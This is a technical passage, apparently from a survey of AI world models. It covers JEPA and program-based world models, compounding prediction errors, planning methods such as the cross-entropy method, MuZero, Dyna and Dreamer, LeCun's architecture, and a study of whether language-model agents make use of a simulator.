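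L = ‖ P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y)) ‖₁

Here y is the full clip, x the clip with patches hidden, and Δ marks where the patches were. The target comes from a second encoder whose weights θ̄ are a slow moving average of the main encoder's weights θ. The *stop-gradient*, sg, prevents training from adjusting the target directly to lower the loss. The procedure works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that there is little theory for why, since it doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

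Others add penalties to the loss. A model called PLDM has one for coordinates that vary too little between images, one for coordinates that duplicate each other, and several more, for seven terms in all. Someone has to balance them with six weights, and Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations to get a good version for their comparison. Their own model, LeWorldModel, needs one penalty and one important weight:

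L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z),  with λ = 0.1

SIGReg requires the encodings Z, taken together, to follow a bell curve in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes each set of projections for its distance from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder maps every image to the same point, so each set of projections is a single spike and the penalty is large. Checking one direction at a time is enough in principle, because Cramér and Wold proved that two distributions that match along every direction are identical.

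LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes for each task. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, linear probes recovered the block's position from the encodings with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with 0.90. In a robot-arm task, they recovered the gripper's position (0.99) but hardly its rotation (0.12). Even a nonlinear probe reached only 0.21 for rotation, compared with 0.92 with DINO-WM's encodings. A planner that uses LeWorldModel's encodings can barely take the gripper's rotation into account.

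The bell-curve requirement may also hurt planning in very simple environments. In a task with two rooms and a door, LeWorldModel planned worse than both rivals. Maes and colleagues suspect that the data vary too little to fill a bell curve in so many dimensions. Yet probes recovered the agent's position in this task almost perfectly, so the problem may be the predicted dynamics or the planner.

V-JEPA 2 is much larger. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot-arm video that included failed attempts. This stage has two losses. One compares each prediction, made from real frames, with the encoding of the next real frame. The other has the model predict two steps ahead, using its first prediction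 as input for the second, which trains it to correct for its own errors.

The team tested the model by finding which single movement it predicted would bring the arm to a goal shown in a picture. The predicted movement was in the right direction but covered only about half the true distance. A robot can tolerate this kind of error if it looks again after every movement.

JEPAs are appealing because they take little compute to run and can learn mostly from plain video. But people can't see what a JEPA predicts unless they train a separate decoder, and they can't tell from the loss which details the encoder has thrown away.

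### World models written as programs

A world model can also be a program or a set of logical rules. In the planning language PDDL, the delivery robot's whole model of driving fits in a few lines:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

A world model might include the rule that a robot can drive from one place to another if it is at the first and the road is open, and that it is then at the second. If a tree blocks the road between the depot and the junction, an operator deletes the fact (open depot junction) and leaves the rule unchanged. *Agent2World* (2025) defines such a model as a set of predicates (like "at" and "open"), a set of actions and a transition function. People can write the model in PDDL or Python.

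Language models can now write these programs. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and five recorded games of random play, and asked for a Python program that computes the legal moves, the next state and the result. Their training objective is the share of N recorded transitions that the program M reproduces:

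accuracy(M) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ M(s_i, a_i) = s′_i ]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each transition becomes a software test. When one fails, the language model gets the error message and revises the program, until all tests pass or it has used 500 calls. For five games in which players see everything, including chess and tic-tac-toe variants invented for the study, this produced correct programs. Games with hidden information were harder, even though the recordings revealed the hidden cards:

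| Game | Accuracy on new transitions | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.5% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues blame gin rummy's long scoring procedure, which has many interlocking steps.

Programs for messier environments need more structure. For physical control tasks, *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) shows a language model 16 sample transitions and asks for several rival hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a short program with at most 12 numerical constants, and at least one must be a simple baseline. *CASSANDRA* (2026) splits the program into functions that check whether an action is allowed, functions that compute the action's effects, and functions that compute what happens regardless of the action, such as paying fixed salaries. The language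 model can then repair a faulty function without changing the others.

An agent can even write its model without being told any rules. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model explores an unfamiliar game and writes a program P that predicts what each action will do. The surrounding software replays the whole interaction history and returns every step that P gets wrong:

mismatches(P) = { i : the prediction of P for step i differs from what happened }

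The program passes only if this set is empty. The check replays the full history because a repair can break something that used to work. In one game, an agent without this check made an edit that improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the full history from 97.7% to 65.2%.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games without instructions, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding software and 99.2% in Schema. The scores compare its efficiency with that of first-time human players. Schema also adds planning and step-by-step checks, so the gain can't be attributed to the program alone. To measure the program's contribution, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with notes in prose. This lowered the score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 72.9% to 58.8% on the ten hardest games.

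Programs need very little data, run the same way every time, and are the easiest kind of world model to inspect and correct. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that they can be verified and reused, but that each environment needs its own. They also need observations that code can handle, such as a board position or a coloured grid, and a delivery robot's camera doesn't supply those. If the environment is itself software, there may be nothing to learn. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) has coding agents read the environment's source code and write a policy from it. (Meta's *CWM* (2025) uses the phrase "code world model" differently, for a language model trained to predict what running code will do.)

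### How prediction errors compound

A rollout uses each prediction as the input for the next one, so a mistake at step 3 affects every later prediction. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. A 50-step rollout is then right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For that rollout to be right nine times in ten, the model would need to get 99.8% of steps right.

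Real errors often aren't independent. A program with one wrong rule fails every time that rule applies and may be perfect everywhere else. And when states are continuous, a prediction is never exactly right, so it makes more sense to ask how far off it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result. Let ε be the largest error in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states. After H steps, the error is at most

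ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

where the right-hand side requires L ≠ 1. Take a one-step error of 1 cm and 50 steps. If each step shrinks gaps by a tenth (L = 0.9), the bound is about 10 cm. If gaps stay the same, it is 50 cm. If each step widens them by a tenth (L = 1.1), it is more than 11 metres. A ball rolling into a bowl is therefore much easier to predict than one balanced on a ridge, even with equally good one-step models. This agrees with Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, who found that the system's own dynamics did more to determine the size and shape of long-range errors than the other factors they studied.

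Designers can slow this growth in error. V-JEPA 2-AC trains on its own predictions, and Dreamer 4 adds slight noise to past frames so that small flaws in them matter less. LeWorldModel predicts five frames ahead at a time, so it needs only five predictions to cover 25 frames. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews such remedies, including periodic correction from fresh observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

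Planning makes errors in the world model more harmful, because a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through one wall, the planner will tend to choose a route through it.

### Signs of a bad model

A good one-step prediction score is weak evidence of a good world model, because consecutive video frames are so alike that a model could score well by copying the last one. A better test is to give the model only the actions and the first few frames of recordings it hasn't seen, then plot its error against the length of the rollout. If its predictions are useless by step twenty, the model can't support a twenty-step plan, even if its one-step predictions are accurate.

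Testers should also keep the starting point fixed and change the action. If the prediction stays the same, the model is ignoring the action and predicting only what usually happens next. Testers should be especially suspicious of predictions for actions that are rare or absent in the data. Assran and colleagues limited their robot to movements of about 13 cm because the model had seen few larger ones. Their model was also sensitive to the camera's position, because it had to infer the direction of each movement from the image alone, and the robot's base was often out of view.

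Average accuracy can hide an error that decides the outcome. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program that lacked the rule passed every test on randomly played games and was at least 98% accurate on the positions its planner visited. But against an opponent with the true rules, it scored 40.4%, where an even match would have given 49.5%. Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm from such a gap as

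danger = (cost in play) × (1 − rarity)^N

where rarity is the chance that one random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of test games. With a rarity of 2.5%, five test games miss the rule 88% of the time and a hundred miss it 8% of the time. For a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games, even a thousand tests would usually miss it. It is better to test on the situations that a planner seeks out. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, 2,000 random playthroughs failed to expose a faulty program, and swapping just one of them for a game by a competent planner exposed it.

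More examples did not help the GPT-5 family models in that study infer the missing rule. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules they are given instead of discovering new ones. That is too strong as a general claim, since Schema's agents found unstated rules in game after game. But those agents used newer models and could choose their own experiments.

Some failures of a world model appear only in use, and a system can watch for them by comparing each prediction with what happens. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not significantly when an object changed colour. Schema stops a plan at the first wrong prediction. When Zeng and colleagues turned this check off, 58% of the agent's actions came after its program had made a wrong prediction in the same plan.

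### Video generators and models that support control

A video generator can produce a convincing street scene and still be useless to a delivery robot, which needs to predict what will happen if it turns left. Wang and colleagues list the typical failures: objects appear or vanish for no reason, shapes drift over long rollouts, and the same action has different effects at different times. They attribute these failures to training, which teaches the models what images tend to follow one another but not the physical laws that explain why.

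Hafner and colleagues directly tested several models of Minecraft by having a person play inside them. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, while the model generated everything on the screen. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4. In Oasis, an earlier model that also generates playable Minecraft video, the player completed 5 with the larger version and none with the smaller one. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that nobody had built. Both models generate video, so the difference lies in how well they respond to actions. Dreamer 4 still made mistakes, such as changing the items in the player's inventory over time.

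Speed also matters because a planner may need thousands of predictions before each action. When Assran and colleagues planned robot movements with Cosmos, a large video generator, each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. The robot also never completed a pick-and-place task with Cosmos.

Even a video model that responds correctly to actions may not give a planner or a safety check the information it needs. A robot's operator might want to know how far away the nearest pedestrian is, but a generated frame contains the answer only as pixels. Of the 163 implemented models that Wang and colleagues examined, only 6 let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of a visual world in a program, and a video model only draws the result, so the operator can look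 up the pedestrian's position as a number.

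## How to choose actions by planning in the model

A world model predicts where an action would lead, and a planner chooses the action. The delivery robot's planner can add up the penalties along each of two routes and take the route with the lower total. A robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so its designer needs a way to search them without listing them all.

The designer also has to decide when the search happens. A system can search the model each time it acts, or it can use the model beforehand to train a policy and then act from that policy alone. If an operator deletes a closed road from the model, a system that searches each time it acts will take the deletion into account in its next decision, whereas a trained policy won't reflect it until the policy is trained further on the updated model.

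### Sampling plans and replanning after each step

In *model-predictive control*, a system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which scales up robot world models, describes sampling as still the workhorse for finding such plans. A common version is the *cross-entropy method*. Assran and colleagues use it to control a robot arm with V-JEPA 2-AC:

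1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw many random action sequences from bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and measure how far the predicted result is from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and give the bell curves the mean and spread of those few.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then carry out the first action of the average plan.
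6. Take a new image and start again.

The score in step 3 is a distance between encodings, and lower is better:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

Here z encodes the current image, s is the arm's position, z_g encodes the goal image, and P is the model's prediction after T actions.

Suppose the only choice is how far to move along a line, and the goal is at 1.5. Four samples land at −0.5, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0. The two closest to the goal are 1.2 and 2.0, so the planner draws the next round of samples from a bell curve with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.4. After a few rounds, nearly all the samples are close to 1.5. In one comparison, Assran and colleagues drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 predictions for one movement.

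With this method, the system plans in its model before every action. If an operator edits a prediction that affects which plan scores best, the next action changes. An edit to an irrelevant prediction, such as one about a road that no good plan would use, correctly leaves the action unchanged.

The planner also has to score the predicted state at the right step. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that look H steps ahead but carry out only the first K steps before replanning. Scoring the predicted state at step H can make a good model look bad, because the agent never carries out the plan that far. When they scored the state at step K, planning recovered on Push-T and on a two-room task. The planner may therefore partly explain why LeWorldModel planned poorly in two rooms even though its encodings captured the agent's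 position almost perfectly.

### Tree search in a learned model

When the options are separate moves, as in chess, a planner can build a tree of possible futures. But the number of branches grows quickly. Five options at each of ten steps give almost ten million sequences, so the planner has to choose which to explore.

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, does this with a learned model. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games without a copy of the rules to search with. It has three learned functions:

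- s₀ = h(o) turns the observation into a latent state.
- (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k) predicts the reward and next state after a move.
- (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k) gives each move a prior probability p and estimates the total reward v still to come.

Each simulation starts from the current state and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through the state, N(s, a) counts those that then tried the move, and c is close to a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new state, f estimates its value, and the search passes the estimate back along the path. After a fixed number of simulations (800 in the board games, 50 in Atari), MuZero tends to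 choose the move it has tried most. Training then adjusts the prior towards those counts, so each search helps improve the prior that guides later searches.

MuZero searches its model when it acts, but its learned prior and value estimate affect how much an edit to the model changes its choice. Suppose the delivery robot used this search, with a prior of 0.9 for the short route, and an operator deleted the closed road from its model. Let Q be 0 for a blocked or untried route and 1 for the open one. The search tries the short route nine times before the second term makes it try the long one. With 50 simulations, the remaining 41 go to the long route, and the robot takes it. With a prior of 0.99, the search would need 99 simulations on the short route before it tried the long one, so 50 would not be enough. The value estimate v can also be out of date if the search stops before it reaches the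 closed road.

In practice, that edit would be hard to make. MuZero trains its latent states to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not to reproduce the observation, so no part of the state has to correspond to a particular road.

### Training a policy on imagined experience

A system can also do its planning in advance. In *Dyna*, which Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, the agent learns from both real and simulated steps:

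1. Take a real action, and correct its stored value with the same prediction-error rule as a model-free agent.
2. Record in the model where the action led and what reward it brought.
3. Pick n remembered situations and actions at random, look up their results in the model, and apply the same correction to each.

In a small maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent without step 3 needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route. An agent that took 50 imagined steps after every real one needed about three trips.

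A Dyna agent chooses each action by looking up its stored values, so deleting the closed road from the model doesn't by itself change the robot's next move. The short route keeps its stored value of −4 until enough imagined steps have propagated the change back to the depot. If the robot has time for these steps before it leaves, it takes the long route on its first trip, as a planner would. Otherwise, it drives towards the tree.

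*Dreamer* applies the idea to camera images. In Oh's description of an imagined rollout, the model encodes a real observation, then alternates between drawing an action from the policy and drawing the next latent state from the learned dynamics. The early Dreamers imagined 15 steps at a time and scored them by working backwards:

R_t = r_t + γ [ (1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) + λ R_{t+1} ]

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v is a learned estimate of all later reward. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout has in the score compared with that estimate. Training changes the policy to increase R. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DayDreamer used this kind of learning on physical robots, and Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone.

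When Dreamer acts, it uses the model's encoder and memory to work out the current state. The policy then picks an action in a single pass, without a rollout. Because the latent dynamics have no part in this choice, an operator who edits them has to retrain the policy before behaviour changes. But skipping the rollout lets Dreamer act almost instantly, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan one movement.

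### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022) proposed a design with both a planner and a policy in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that sets out a vision and reports no working system. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The **world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states, including the results of proposed actions. It should be able to represent several possible futures.
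- The **cost** module computes one number for the agent's "discomfort". Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like damage and wasted energy. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
- The **actor** proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** holds current and predicted states with their costs.
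- The **configurator** adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

The system can act in two modes, which JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning* compares to a practised driver and a new one. In the fast mode, a policy maps the perceived state directly to an action. In the slow mode, known as model-predictive control, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, the cost module scores them, and the actor revises the sequence before acting. The slow mode's choices can then train the fast policy, so that the system can use a skill without planning each time. An operator who later edits the world model would need to retrain the policy as well.

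LeCun also wants planning at several levels. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the upper level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and makes the airport a subgoal. The lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. He advises other researchers to replace reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

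### What researchers have built

V-JEPA 2-AC carries out the slow mode on real robot arms. Assran and colleagues tested it in two labs that do not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task per lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned by imitation from more than a million robot recordings and that they trained further on the same collection of arm recordings. The success rates are averages over the two labs:

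| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

For the last two tasks, the researchers gave the system a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, as well as the final goal, and it switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had therefore divided each task into stages, and the planner only had to match the next picture. In the timed comparison with the video generator Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead.

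Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, varied the parts of such systems one at a time. The cross-entropy method worked best overall. Methods that follow the gradient of the score (the direction in which it improves fastest) did well on simulated arm tasks where the robot could head straight for the goal, but very badly in mazes, where the robot may first have to move away from the goal and following the gradient leads to a dead end.

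The best training choices also depended on the setting. In simulation, models planned best after training on two-step rollouts, and larger networks didn't help. On real robot recordings, six-step rollouts and larger networks did better. In both settings, models given two frames planned much better than models given one, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Sensor readings of the robot's own position also helped. Without them, a simulated arm got near the goal and then swung back and forth around it.

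Terver and colleagues' combined design beat DINO-WM on every task, for example with success rates of 79% against 64% on a task with a wall and 70% against 66% on Push-T. On a simple simulated kitchen task, putting an object in place, it scored 31% and V-JEPA 2-AC scored 33%. Both rates are low, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Terver and colleagues also stress that a model can accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and the plans made with it can still fail.

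A planner's success rate can also overstate its ability, so it needs to be compared with how often doing nothing succeeds. In the tests reported in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a robot that stood still passed 69% of the time, and one that carried out a known solution passed 90%. The cross-entropy method reached 75% with DINO-WM and 80% with V-JEPA 2-AC, so with DINO-WM it gained only 6 of the 21 percentage points between standing still and the known solution. Further training on clips that resembled the planner's own inputs raised the rates to 82% and 84%, respectively.

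The planners so far mostly fail when they must move away from a goal to reach it. An arm that has to put a cup on the far side of a table must first reach back for the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal picture. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, adds a second world model that predicts further ahead. Its inputs are *macro-actions*, short codes that each stand for a series of movements. An upper planner uses this model to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for an ordinary planner below. Both levels replan as new images arrive.

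| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar maze, 13 to 16 squares | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner on the real arm was V-JEPA 2-AC without the intermediate pictures. With those pictures, it placed the cup 80% of the time and the box 65%, so the upper level does nearly as well as people at dividing up the task, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different training data. A strong robot policy, π0.5-DROID, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box after training on about 77 times as much data, but it received its goals in words instead of pictures.

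The longer steps help partly because they limit compounding errors. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model takes up to 16 steps and the upper model takes one. The lower model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues at LeCun's startup AMI published *H-JEPA*, a version whose levels each learn their own latent state. It has LeWorldModel at the bottom and up to three more levels trained above it. In a maze that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict over long periods. LeWorldModel alone reached the goal 18% of the time, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four.

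Zhang and colleagues then tested where the gain came from. The full system succeeded 73% of the time. When they kept the three-level model but planned only at the bottom, measuring the distance to the goal in the top level's latent state, success was 22%. When all three levels shared one latent state, success was a little over half the full system's rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining subgoals with separate latent states. On Push-T the three-level model did poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data.

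H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot. For real arms, Zhang and colleagues compared its plans with recorded human movements, and it did better than the single-level model. AMI is also trying larger models. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that RoboJEPA has predictors of up to 8 billion parameters, and that its developers claim planning performance depends predictably on computing power.

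Of LeCun's six modules, these systems have working perception, world models that handle short tasks, and an actor that can search. Their world models return one prediction, but LeCun wanted several. Terver and colleagues point out that such a model learns the average of the possible futures. If a ball could roll to the left or right of a post, the model would predict that it hits the post.

The rest of the architecture is mostly missing. The cost module only measures distance to a goal image, with no hard-wired cost for damage and no critic. The memory holds only a few recent frames. No system has a configurator, so researchers choose the encoder and network size by hand, using one combination for mazes and another for real robot arms. According to JEPA Wiki, no system of this type has yet used its plans to train a fast policy. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had worked out how to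 train the critic or the configurator, or how to use the memory. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun still called the complete architecture a "long-term vision".

### How planners exploit a model's errors

A plan can look best only because the model overestimates its value. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 2.5 on average. The figure is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000, so considering more plans makes the overestimate larger. Decision analysts call this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*.

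Search still pays if the plans really differ and the errors are modest. If the true values also follow a bell curve around 0, the share of the best plan's apparent value that is real is, on average,

σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v is the spread of the true values and σ_e the spread of the errors. With both equal to 1, the best of 100 plans looks worth 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. If the errors are three times as large, it looks worth 7.9 and is worth 0.8.

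The problem is worst when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose all 100 plans are again worth 0, but the model's errors are around 0.1 for 90 familiar plans and around 3 for 10 unfamiliar ones. The best-looking plan will be one of the unfamiliar 10 more than 99 times out of 100. A planner therefore tends to choose actions that are missing from the training data. The cross-entropy method strengthens this tendency because each round samples new plans around those that looked best in the previous round.

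Errors in the model also affect safety rules. LeCun's design includes guardrail costs that penalise dangerous predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan stays clear of a pedestrian, the guardrail adds no penalty, and the planner may choose the plan because of that error.

One remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models with different starting weights or different samples of the data. Averaging the predictions of five models with independent errors reduces the false 2.5 to about 1.1. But models trained on the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance of their errors is shared, the figure falls only to 1.9. Running five models on the same hardware would also increase V-JEPA 2-AC's time per movement from 16 seconds to about 80.

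The planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble:

score = average prediction − κ × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose four models predict −2, −4, −5 and −9 for an alley that the delivery robot has never used. The average is −5 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, while all four models predict −7 for the familiar long route. With κ = 0.5, the alley scores about −6.3 and the robot takes it. With κ = 1, the alley scores about −7.5 and the robot stays on the familiar route. Someone has to choose κ, and a high value may keep the robot from ever discovering a good shortcut. The penalty also misses any error that all the models share. Assran and colleagues use a cruder form of caution by capping the size of the arm's movements, which means the arm needs more of them.

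Shorter plans give errors less time to build up, but they ignore whatever happens later. If the tree is three steps down the road and the robot plans only two steps ahead, its plan won't account for the obstruction. Designers often add a learned estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan. That estimate is a stored number, like the model-free robot's −4, so editing what the model predicts beyond that point doesn't change it.

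Replanning corrects errors that show up in the next observation. If each movement covers only half the remaining distance, as V-JEPA 2-AC's did in one test, only a sixteenth of the original distance remains after four movements. But planning the 18 movements for one pick-and-place task takes almost five minutes. Replanning also comes too late if the first action breaks a plate. And if the model wrongly includes a gap in a wall, a robot that drives into the wall and replans will try the same gap again unless it has corrected the model.

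## Getting language-model agents to use a simulator

A planner has to use its world model, because it picks an action by comparing the scores of predicted results. A *language-model agent* is a language model that works on a task by writing actions, such as a click or a command, and reading what happens. It can ignore a prediction, because the prediction is just more text, or another image, alongside everything else it has read. For example, it could read an accurate prediction that the short route ends at a fallen tree and still write the command to take that route.

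In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that language-model agents most need a simulator for tasks where each real action takes a lot of time or money, such as controlling robots or running laboratory experiments. They do less well at these tasks than at games, mathematics and coding, where practice is quick and cheap and they already do very well.

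### Three sources of foresight

A language model can itself act as the simulator, working in text. Hao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with RAP ("reasoning via planning"). In RAP, one language model both proposes steps and predicts the state each would lead to, while a tree search like MuZero's decides which branches to explore. WebDreamer, published by Gu and colleagues in 2024, applies the idea to websites. Before the system clicks on anything, a language model describes what each candidate click would do, and the system scores the descriptions. In both cases the surrounding program compares the options, so these systems are still planners that use a language model as the world model.

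A simulator's predictions can be wrong in ways that a planner exploits. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for a language model that predicts the outcomes of research proposals. The system tests a few of the proposals with the highest predicted value and adds the real outcomes to the records that the model predicts from.

A designer can also give the agent an outside simulator as a tool and let the agent decide when to call it, or train the agent to predict the results of its actions in the hope that it will choose better ones. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that use a world model only in training from agents that can also look ahead with it when they act. Some of the language-model agents below learn to predict results in training but are not asked for predictions when they act.

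### An experiment with an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents make good use of a simulator when they have one. On each turn t, the agent A reads the record T of everything so far. It then writes an action a and chooses where to try it, in the real environment E or in the simulator W:

(c_t, a_t) = A(T_t),  where c_t is E or W

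- If the agent chooses W, the simulator predicts the result of the action from the current state. The program adds the prediction to the record, and the real state stays as it was.
- If the agent chooses E, the action takes effect, and the program adds the real result to the record.

The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or has used 15 turns. No step compares the predictions or picks the best one, so the outcome depends on what the agent writes after reading them.

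The researchers ran the loop in three modes. In the first, they hid the simulator from the agent. In the second, the instructions described the simulator and let the agent choose whether to use it. In the third, the instructions required the agent to run a simulation before every real action. They tested nine models that accept images as well as text: four GPT models from OpenAI, two Llama 4 models from Meta and three Qwen2.5-VL models from Alibaba.

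The four agentic tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, finding an object in a room, moving things with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. For these tasks, the simulator returned up to three images of what would happen. It was an exact copy of the environment, so poor prediction can't explain any failures.

| Model | Episodes with a simulator call, when optional | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
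|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access to the simulator lowered the success rate of six of the nine models. The abstract reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick, which called the simulator in almost every episode, lost 8 percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points, and differences that small could easily be chance in a single run. Requiring the models to use the simulator made all nine perform worse.

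The other tasks were multiple-choice questions about images, many about how objects relate in space. The simulator was Wan2.1, which generates video from the agent's description. Five of the nine models called it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Access to it changed average accuracy by at most a point. The often-quoted "fewer than 1%" figure comes from these questions, and an agent may be right not to consult a video generator about a photograph.

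### How much of the loss the simulator caused

Qian and colleagues also say that agents misused about 15% of predicted rollouts. That figure seems to correspond to the share of agentic episodes that succeeded with the simulator hidden but failed with it available, about 14% across all nine models. But about 11% of episodes changed in the opposite direction, so the net loss was only about three percentage points.

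Many of those changes had nothing to do with simulation. In room search, Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only 0.3% of episodes, yet 15.7% of all episodes went from success to failure between the two modes, and 15.3% went from failure to success. Longer instructions and ordinary variation between runs must account for nearly all of these changes, so the 15% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents misuse predictions.

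The results for compulsory use have a different problem, which is that a simulated turn appears to use up one of the 15 turns, just as a real one does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate while searching a room, it spent on average 13.9 of its 14.7 turns in the simulator. That left less than one turn for moving, and its success rate on this task fell from 26% to 5%. It managed its turns badly, but the result is weak evidence about whether it understood the predictions. The turn limit explains less of GPT-5's drop in performance, since GPT-5 still took about seven real turns per episode, not many fewer than it took with the simulator hidden.

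A weaker form of the main finding still holds despite these problems. Agents with a perfect simulator should have improved, at least on tasks where they often failed without one, but most agents did not improve.

### What to simulate, how to read it, how to act on it

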